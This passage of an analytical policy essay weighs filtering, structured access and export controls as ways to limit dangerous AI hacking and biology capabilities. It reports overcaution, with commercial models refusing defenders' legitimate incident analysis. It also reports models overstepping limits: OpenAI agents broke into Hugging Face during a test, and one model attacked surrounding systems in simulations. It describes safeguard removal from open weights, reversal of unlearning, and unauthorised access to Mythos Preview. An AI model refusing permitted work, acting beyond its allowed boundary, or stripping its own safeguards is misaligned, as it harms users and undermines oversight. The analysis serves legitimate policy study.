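The figures count the material that analysts found, not the people who have the tools. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets of images of the same child. The figures also don't measure the effect of the new EU prohibitions, which did not yet apply in the first half of 2026.

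Children are also reporting more fakes. In those six months, Report Remove, a service that helps children get intimate images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports involving pictures that the child believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of the pictures may have been made with ordinary editing software.

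Bans can do the most against tools that people come across easily. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* describes chatbot sites that offered sexual conversations with simulated child characters and could generate criminal images. Members of the public had found them through advertisements on mainstream social media. Advertising networks, app stores and payment companies can cut off such businesses, and the threat of a fine gives them a reason to look for them.

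Many other makers use the latest models, powerful hardware and methods that can take months to master. They do not need an app shop, so the police have to find them through the images they share, the payments they make or the devices they carry. Under the British law, a company that hosts users' files can lose its legal protection if it learns that a file is an image generator and does not remove it promptly. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that border officers can require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains child abuse material. Because possessing the tool is an offence, prosecutors will not have to prove which images a suspect made with it.

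These powers may deter people who have a job or a reputation to lose, and they make it harder to run a business selling the tools. But someone who keeps an old model on an offline computer and shares nothing gives the police very little to find. Such bans can't eliminate the tools, but they are still worth having because they can reduce the number of users and the harm they do.

### Preventing a capability before anyone creates it

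A supporter of elimination can concede all of this and reply that governments should act earlier. Before anyone has created a capability, there are no copies to find, no holders who depend on it, and no stronger model to distil, and would-be builders don't know whether it can be built. This is a good reply because acting early avoids the obstacles that defeated elimination in the other cases. Success then depends on whether everyone able to build the capability can be persuaded or forced not to.

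States have sometimes managed this kind of restraint. Lamberth and Scharre list successful early bans on blinding lasers, biological weapons, using the environment as a weapon, placing nuclear weapons in space or on the seabed, and building military bases in Antarctica or on the moon. They suggest that a weapon may be easier to ban before armed forces rely on it.

Most of these technologies, however, were expensive or not very attractive. A base on the moon would have been very expensive and achieved little, and the nuclear powers could already hide missiles better in submarines than on the seabed. The record on biological weapons, the most worrying item on the list, is poor. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them and then secretly ran an enormous programme for years.

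Human reproductive cloning is a better example for supporters of restraint. Some people would pay for it, and it would require a skilled laboratory but not a large industrial site. Yet nobody is known to have produced a cloned child in the three decades since scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. Restraint on editing the genes of human embryos proved weaker, and one researcher was enough to break it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A court later sent him to prison for three years, which may have discouraged others.

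A scientist who wants to obey a ban on human cloning knows how, because nobody clones a person by accident. AI developers often lack that certainty, because a model can gain a dangerous capability as a by-product of other improvements. Mythos Preview's hacking skill arose this way. To prevent it, governments would have had to hold back AI coding in general, which companies value highly and which has little to do with crime in most of its uses. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all AI to 19th-century states declaring "No industrialization".

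A government also has to define what it is banning before it has seen it. Before the First World War, the European powers banned poison gas only if it was released from projectiles. Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, used canisters, which the ban didn't cover. A rule that forbids one method of training a dangerous model could fail in the same way if developers found another method.

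Prevention also becomes harder with time. As methods generally improve, a training run becomes cheaper even if nobody has ever carried it out, so a ban that at first covers a handful of companies may soon have to cover hundreds of laboratories.

Prevention is therefore most plausible for a capability that requires a deliberate, expensive and recognisable project and that few legitimate users want. A model trained specifically to make viruses more transmissible might meet these conditions if it needed rare data that laboratories could withhold. Leaving that data out of one company's model would achieve much less, because any other developer with the data could still use it.

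## Whether a model can be released without the dangerous capability

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data could still make a company's own model safer to publish. If the weights never contained the ability, it would matter much less that nobody can recall them. Users could download, study and adapt the model, and governments would have no dangerous copies to look for. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that openness and safety can be compatible, though they concede that the most promising safeguards all have problems.

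### Hiding an ability, removing it, or never teaching it

The main safeguards differ in what happens to the ability itself:

- Refusal training gives a finished model examples of dangerous requests, each paired with a refusal. The ability stays in the weights, but the model declines to use it.
- Unlearning is further training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model.
- Data filtering takes the relevant texts out before training starts, so that the model never learns what they contain.
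- Tamper resistance is the property of being costly to retrain. A model has it if someone who holds the weights needs a lot of data, skill or computing power to produce the unwanted ability.

Refusal training gives little protection once the weights are public, because users can remove the refusals. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face holds thousands of models with their safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. *Beyond the Binary*, by the same researchers, adds that well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model. Safeguards can also fail in unaltered models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests.

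Unlearning is meant to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. One of the strongest methods, circuit breaking, retrains a model so that dangerous text produces internal signals unrelated to those it produced before. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, conclude from earlier experiments that a few hundred steps of further training or fewer, each adjusting the weights once, can consistently undo such methods. They think the knowledge largely survives unlearning, which would explain why it comes back so quickly.

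### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering training data lasts longer. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the data unfiltered for one model and removed documents related to dual-use biology for the others.

The filter used key terms that an existing model extracted from 24,453 documents on subjects relevant to biological weapons. The strictest version deleted every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of training and 9% from a shorter final stage. In a less strict version, a second program read the suspect documents from the final stage and kept the harmless ones, which reduced the deletions there to about 5%. Filtering with both steps used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

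O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. Its questions are harmless in themselves and stand in for more dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. In this format the filtered models did about as well as chance. They saw no loss in common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

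They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much training as models protected by earlier methods. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

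Each attempt at such an attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily afford a few thousand more training steps, but they expect suitable training data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good material for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. They did not test how much effort an attacker would need to put into the data.

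Filtering was much less effective when the prompt supplied the relevant information. On 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, the filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because they could still use facts they had never learned. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood an attack that combined further training with the supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper with a search tool may not need the model. This is reassuring if the danger lies in a single fact, but less so if a model can search hundreds of papers and apply them to the user's problem. A 6.9-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to that risk. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a model that size might work out some of the filtered facts from the biology left in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues call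 for experiments to test how well filtering works on larger models.

### Facts, habits and genomes

Related experiments suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on behaviour. Lee and colleagues also suppressed abilities robustly by training on filtered data, but their models had at most 500 million parameters and they tested only 500 steps of retraining. Two other teams filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones.

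O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise scientific facts because those facts come from a small share of the documents. A tendency to be abusive, or to go along with a criminal's request, needs no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. If this is right, filtering can keep a model from learning a subject but cannot prevent these tendencies.

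Replacing the missing facts with false ones did not help. The researchers had another model rewrite the biology documents with errors in them and added the altered versions to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped them guess the answers.

Models trained on DNA instead of text show that leaving dangerous data out of training protects less when an attacker can get that data elsewhere. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences released in 2025. James Black and colleagues later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it regained some of the missing predictive ability. Public databases hold many viral genomes, so an attacker may not have to pay experts to assemble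 the data, but would still need materials and laboratory skill to use the results.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out

A model can do most of the work customers pay for without knowing much about dangerous viruses. Hacking overlaps far more with that work. To fix a crash, a programmer has to work out which input caused it and what the program then did with its memory, and someone writing an exploit starts the same way. A training data filter strict enough to keep Mythos Preview from learning to hack might also have made it much worse at programming.

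A coding agent can also make up for missing knowledge as it works. It can look up a technique, try an unusual input and see within seconds whether the program crashes. Testing an idea in biology usually takes a laboratory. The weakness O'Brien and colleagues found when they supplied outside information is therefore likely to matter more for hacking than for biology.

Removing offensive skills from a model also makes it less useful to defenders, who use the same skills to find weaknesses in their own systems. Many pay specialists to break in and report what they find. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their software, including old systems that receive little attention.

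### Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two Chinese developers tried to reduce their models' hacking ability in the autumn of 2026. In November the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had reduced offensive functions, after the Chinese government proposed banning exports of such technology.

According to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, Tencent limited Hy4's security training to defensive work, such as finding and repairing flaws. It excluded material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses. The company's own specialists then found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software.

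This result does not show that the filter worked, because a model can also fail hacking tests for lack of general ability. The filter also left in the ability to find flaws, which attackers need as much as defenders do. Tencent's claims about biology are similarly hard to interpret. UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards* reports that Hy4 has substantial biological knowledge but is worse at designing open-ended experiments than some of the most advanced models, which could be true of a model without any filtering.

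The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the text used midway through K3.1 Pro's training and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success. The company kept general coding material. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The measures lowered the score by about a tenth, but K3.1 Pro still did better than Kimi K3.

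The filter may have come too late to do more. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built the new model on Kimi K3 and mainly changed the later training. If so, anything Kimi K3 learned about hacking in its main training run was already in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the start.

The Indian Express noted that nobody had independently verified Moonshot's figures. The closest independent evidence is a test of Kimi K3, in which UK AISI and CAISI had the model attack AISI's simulated corporate network ten times. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack once. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if it was given initial access and told to attack. If K3.1 Pro outperforms Kimi K3, as Moonshot claims, it can probably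 do at least as much.

Moonshot said it would publish the weights by 4 November. With the weights, outsiders could measure how much further training it takes to restore the lost part of the score. That amount matters more for containment than the score itself. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no method can completely eliminate a model's risk.

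### Testing a model after someone has altered it

Developers can learn how well a safeguard protects published weights only by trying to defeat it. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in 2025 by fine-tuning the model for malicious tasks and testing the result. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks but presented no comparable tests.

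Such tests appear to be rare. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers' usual tests suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They proposed four standards for testing open-weight models and applied them to 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. The review predates Hy4 and K3.1 Pro. A model that fails the standards is not necessarily dangerous, but without suitable tests its developer has little basis for estimating how much work an attacker would need to do.

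The tools for making open models safer are also at an early stage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper) lists 16 unsolved problems, from choosing training data to monitoring what happens to models after release.

### What removal has to cost an attacker

A safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. Removal works to the extent that restoring the ability costs more than obtaining it by another route. Let R be the cost of restoring the ability to a filtered model, including data, experts and computing power. Let A be the cost of the cheapest alternative, such as hiring a specialist, tricking a closed model or downloading a different open one. A rational attacker pays whichever is lower:

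cost to the attacker = min(R, A)

Suppose that restoring a hacking skill costs $50,000 (R) and hiring a specialist costs $20,000 (A). Filtering then raises the attacker's cost from almost nothing to $20,000. A better filter that raised R to $500,000 would add no protection, because the attacker would still hire the specialist. If another developer published an unfiltered model of equal ability, A would fall to roughly the cost of a download, and the filter would no longer protect against that skill.

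R can also collapse after a single success, because a restored model is a file that others can copy. Whoever spends the $50,000 can sell the result to 100 customers for $500 each, or publish it, as users already do with models stripped of their refusals. Restoration therefore has to be too expensive for the most determined group that might share or sell the model, not just for a typical criminal.

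For hacking, unfiltered alternatives already exist. Before Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson. This helped those organisations but left the hacking ability in the weights, as Epoch AI's Firefox exploits showed. Removing that ability from Hy4 or K3.1 Pro would hardly hinder an attacker who can run GLM-5.3. Developers can also undermine their own filters by publishing an unfiltered early version of a model. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* shows that the company had already published the weights of an early version of Hy4. If that version was unfiltered, attackers could start from it.

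Filtering can therefore make the most difference to abilities that no public model has yet. Moonshot says it does not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard would still allow it to release the best downloadable hacking model, as long as a closed model is better.

If a developer holds back a new ability, the benefit lasts only until someone else publishes an unfiltered model that has it. At the pace of Chinese releases in 2026, that could take only a few months unless the leading developers all agreed to filter their models. Such an agreement should be easier to reach for dangerous biology than for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out dangerous biology caused almost no loss of general performance, whereas a developer that thoroughly filters out hacking may lose customers to a rival whose model writes better code.

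## Whether a capability can be kept within a company, a vetted group or a country

A developer that cannot remove a dangerous ability without spoiling its model can still keep the weights and choose who uses them. This is local control, and it depends on three conditions. The capability must not easily cross the boundary. Whoever runs the boundary must be able to notice intruders and cut them off. Finally, an equal capability must not be available from anyone outside, because excluded users could turn to that supplier. A company or a government can do a lot about the first two conditions but very little about the third.

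### Using a model without holding it

Companies usually keep control of a capability through structured access. Users send requests to a model on the developer's servers and receive its answers, but never its weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) compares the arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model, which of its abilities they may use, and for what purpose. The developer can build them into the model, for example by training it to refuse, or into the access procedure, for example by vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or making their own version. Without them, use controls are largely ineffective, because a user who can retrain a model can train the refusals out of it.

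Shevlane thinks that publishing a model and holding back only the dangerous part works badly for dual-use technology, because any know-how that is enough for the good uses is also enough for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft published without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its makers worried about offensive replies. Users couldn't use the model until they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

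The owner of a model on a server can monitor and refuse requests, withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous, and sell access to the model for only one purpose. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a product in which business customers run Mythos 5 to scan their code for flaws and suggest repairs. Some misuse would still look like ordinary use, because a customer who scans a popular open-source library also learns about the flaws in everyone else's copy.

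### What the weights have to withstand

Structured access fails if somebody steals the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examined 38 distinct kinds of attack and set out five levels of security, according to the attackers that each should stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professional hackers who try their luck without much preparation.
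- Level 3 stops organised cybercrime groups and disloyal insiders.
- Level 4 stops the routine operations of leading state hackers.
- Level 5 stops most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Level 5 is extremely demanding because it assumes attackers with state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public, as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes them. The first version of that standard came out only in May 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier developers does not reach this level. Developers do not publish their own ratings, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level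 4.

If that guess is roughly right, a leading company can probably keep its weights from an ordinary criminal but not from a determined major power. Such a theft would mean the capability was no longer contained within one country, even if the thief kept the weights secret.

Research methods are harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but RAND points out that insights about algorithms also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. A rival who learns them can train an equally capable model without stealing the weights.

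A company also has to stop the model itself from acting beyond the boundary. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it applied to customers at the time would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later simulation of that test without those safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of attempts, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. Because these are the company's own results from a simulation, they are weak evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere.

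### Who got Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic chose the partners for Mythos Preview mainly by how much damage an attack on them could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on the code of any of the roughly 150 organisations added in June could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new partners supplied software to other organisations or worked in power, water and healthcare. All had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining.

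OpenAI restricted access to some of a model's functions. In September it rated Astra its first model with "Critical" hacking ability, meaning that Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company planned a general release but kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of testers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

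OpenAI's vetting programme, Daybreak, has a lower tier, Blue, and a higher tier, Red. By late November, organisations generally needed Red approval to use Astra with fewer refusals, and individuals could not apply for it. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Signing a contract is not enough to get approval. Users in the programme must accept monitoring and limits on what they may test.

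On 7 April, the first day of Project Glasswing, a handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord gained access to Mythos Preview, according to a Bloomberg investigation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from another company, Mercor. Two weeks later, the group was still using the model. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the group had access before CISA, the American government's cyber-defence agency.

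The group did not use the model for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems. Nothing in these reports suggests that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. The weakness was in enforcement, because an undetected intruder can keep using the model.

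David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people probably had access through their employers. Arithmetic supports this view. If each user independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39% with 500 users and 86% with 2,000. Lindner also inferred that China must already have breached the model, but offered no evidence beyond the ease of this intrusion.

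### Defenders on the wrong side of the safeguards

Vetted programmes exist because a developer often can't tell from a request alone who is making it. OpenAI tested its models on advanced security requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model in August 2026, completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with approval for Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes some safeguards that interfere with routine defensive work, but defenders who had passed this first round of vetting got little more help with these advanced requests than unvetted customers did.

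Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a gain against attackers, but it doesn't measure how often Astra refuses legitimate defenders.

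Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that during an attack, the company's staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events left by the intruder, which meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code. The first commercial models they tried blocked the requests because the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reports that Anthropic's models were among those that refused.

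The company ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The stolen passwords and keys in the logs also stayed inside the company. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) points out the oddity that an American model had attacked an American company, which turned to a Chinese model for help.

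Hugging Face says that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before an incident. Prior approval from the developer of a closed model might also have solved the problem, but only for an organisation that had applied in time and was willing to send the data outside. Many small organisations have neither an approved account nor the chips to run a large model, so a boundary that works against attackers can still leave these organisations without help during an incident.

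### The Fable 5 order

The US government tried to impose a national boundary in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic had announced the public release of Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards sent risky questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5, available only to vetted partners, had fewer restrictions. Officials then heard reports that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic considered the problem narrow.

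On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's employees in the United States. The company could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. A rule meant to keep a capability inside the country therefore took it away from Americans as well. According to Red Hot Cyber, even the vetted defenders in Project Glasswing lost access.

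On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the order, but only for Mythos 5. It ended the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, so the national restriction lasted 18 days.

Its legal basis was untested. The department relied on two powers:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
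- The export regulations allow the department to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown identifies several legal difficulties with the order. The department had held in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely through the cloud was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the law, which would probably be unnecessary if the department already had that power. No earlier order had used a country-specific rule to exclude all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Withdrawing the order did not settle these questions.

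Critics of the order think it drove foreign users towards open models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and that Rio de Janeiro's city government released a model the day after that. They describe these releases as responses to American policy. Training such a model takes longer than a day or two, so the developers must have started before the order, though the marketing may have been a response to it. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. The Chinese models' share rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. The order was less than three weeks old when they wrote, so most of that growth must have come before it.

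Their argument about trust is stronger. Foreign hospitals and banks that rely on an American model now know that the US government can cut them off overnight. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its model as free from the risk of export controls, and even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers abroad to consider open weights. If enough customers follow that advice, trying to keep a capability within one country will strengthen the outside suppliers that can make it available elsewhere.

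### When exclusivity ends

A boundary protects a capability only until the earliest of three events. If T_leak is the time until outsiders get the capability through a leak or theft, T_rival the time until another developer offers it to them, and T_open the time until somebody publishes an equal open-weight model, then

exclusivity = min(T_leak, T_rival, T_open)

The tests described earlier put the open-weight lag in hacking at roughly four to seven months. Applying that lag to Mythos Preview gives this timeline:

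| Date | Event | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic gives the model to about 50 organisations | 0 |
| 2 June 2026 | Anthropic announces about 150 more | 2 |
| 7 August 2026 | An equal open-weight model arrives, if the lag is four months | 4 |
| 7 November 2026 | An equal open-weight model arrives, if the lag is seven months | 7 |

The last two rows are projected from the measured lag, which may not hold after a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. Anthropic forecast a somewhat longer lag. In June, it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or 8 to 14 months after the announcement.

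Perfect security would not change either estimate. If an equally capable open-weight model arrives after seven months, protecting the weights for ten years gives the company no more exclusivity than protecting them for seven months. Security still matters because a theft in the first week would end exclusivity much sooner, and because the company has newer models to protect.

Vetting also uses up part of defenders' head start. On the projected dates, an organisation that joined on 2 June had two to five months before attackers could get an equally capable model. One still waiting for approval in November might have had no head start.

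### Why a lead is not containment

Anthropic and OpenAI can reply that they will have moved on by then. A developer that keeps improving its models always has a newer capability that nobody outside can match, and it can keep that one behind the boundary. Suppose that the best closed model gains one level of hacking skill every six months and the best open-weight model follows six months behind:

| Month | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Who can use level 1 |
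|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Level 1 | Level 0 | Vetted users |
| 6 | Level 2 | Level 1 | Anyone able to run the open model |
| 12 | Level 3 | Level 2 | Anyone able to run either open model |

The leader is one level ahead in every row, but level 1 was no longer contained from month 6. In Toner's terms, the leader has kept control of a frontier target but not of a fixed one.

A company can restrict an ability to vetted users and later include it in a mainstream product. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores on CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking ability. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to a small set of vetted organisations, scored 61.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, from a class of models that Anthropic sells more widely, scored 67.6% when testers switched off its safeguards. Anthropic had protected this level of ability by choosing its customers, but now relied on the safeguards in Opus 5.5.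 The stronger Mythos 5.2, which scored 76.3%, went to vetted users.

A lead can still help defenders, and a government may want its own agencies to have the best tools. These benefits depend on using the lead before others catch up. OpenAI expects frontier hacking ability to spread beyond the few organisations that have it.

### Who decides who may defend themselves

A boundary can be unfair even if it holds. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were deciding which defenders could use the best tools while also selling those tools. A security firm that has done nothing wrong can lose business if they turn it away and accept its competitor.

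This objection is hard to dismiss because so many defenders are excluded. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced capabilities. The roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing at that point were at most one in a thousand of them. OpenAI has said it doesn't think it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but the company still approves or rejects the applications.

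Anthropic's choice of partners partly answers the objection. When a partner repairs software that millions of people use, everyone who installs the repair benefits, including people Anthropic would never have given access. These repairs don't help a company that needs to secure software it wrote itself or investigate a break-in immediately.

Shevlane argues that structured access need not concentrate power in technology companies, because governments could regulate access decisions or developers could hand them to someone else. An outside body could publish its criteria, give reasons for a refusal and hear appeals. These steps would make access decisions fairer, but each would use up part of a head start of a few months.

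Government control guarantees none of these protections. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials did not publish the Fable 5 order or their reasons for it. Some observers suspected that they had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Foreign defenders had even less say than American ones, although many run the same software and face the same attackers.

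## Whether a capability can be suppressed for decades

However well a company restricts a capability to its own customers, the restriction works only until someone else supplies the same capability. Governments that want to suppress a capability for decades have to deal with every supplier and every would-be holder in the world throughout that time. Their success depends on how many unauthorised holders there are and whether any of them shares the capability.

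### How falling costs become an enforcement burden

In the economic framework by Sytsma, which RAND published in August 2026, falling costs widen the gap between the number of actors who want a capability and the number who may have it. The authorities have to deter, block or catch everyone in that gap, and the regime fails if this burden grows beyond what it can sustain. In symbols, if c is the current cost, D(c) is the number of actors who value the capability at more than c, and T is the number of holders the regime tolerates, then

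gap = D(c) − T

In this invented example, a capability is worth $500 million to each of 10 states, $5 million to each of 200 criminal groups, and $50,000 to each of 10,000 individuals, and the regime tolerates 10 holders.

| Cost of acquiring the capability | Who finds it worth the cost | D(c) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | States | 10 | 0 |
| $1 million | States and criminal groups | 210 | 200 |
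| $10,000 | States, criminal groups and individuals | 10,210 | 10,200 |

Everyone's motives are the same in every row. At the sixfold yearly fall that Ho and colleagues estimate, the regime would move from the first row to the last in a little over five years.

According to Sytsma, a regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. RAND's summary of the framework does not list the conditions.

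Export controls and rules for cloud companies make a capability more expensive to acquire. They deter only actors who value the capability at more than the old cost but less than the new one. If controls double the cost from $1 million to $2 million, a group that values the capability at $1.5 million gives up. A group that values it at $5 million still acquires it, and an individual who values it at $50,000 would not have paid even the original $1 million.

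The effect also wears off. If controls multiply the cost by m, and the underlying cost falls by a factor of g each year, the cost is back where it started after

t = ln(m) / ln(g) years

If the cost of reproducing a capability falls sixfold each year, controls that double the cost delay the capability's spread by about five months, and controls that raise it tenfold delay the spread by about 15 months. Improvements in chips alone have made the same computing power about 1.4 times cheaper each year. To cancel 30 years of that trend, controls would have to make the capability about 24,000 times more expensive, even if training methods never improved again. Sytsma therefore expects such controls to delay the spread for a limited time rather than contain the capability permanently.

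Governments can suppress a capability for longer by choosing enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of suspects rises. Visiting every suspect costs a hundred times as much when there are a hundred times as many. A rule that a few chip makers or cloud companies apply to all their customers costs much less for each extra suspect, but it works only while suspects need those companies. Sytsma expects that, in the long run, control of the models will give way to control of the other things an attacker needs.

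Controls can also push people towards suppliers that a government cannot supervise. When commercial models refused to analyse an attack, for example, Hugging Face's staff turned to an open-weight model on their own machines. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) describes a model in which users choose between channels that society can monitor and channels it cannot, according to their relative cost. Depending on how users respond, a policy that changes those costs can reduce uncontrolled spread, make no difference or speed it up. A regime that drives thousands of legitimate users to unmonitored channels also makes the few dangerous users harder to identify.

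### How many escapes a regime can afford

Call it an escape when an unauthorised actor acquires the capability before the authorities notice. A rough estimate is

expected escapes per year = capable actors × share who try each year × share of attempts missed

Purely for illustration, we assume that 5% of capable actors try each year and that the authorities miss 5% of attempts. For the last column, we also assume that one in ten escaped holders publishes the capability and that escapes are independent.

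| Capable actors | Attempts per year | Escapes per year | Escapes in 30 years | Chance that nobody publishes in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 86% |
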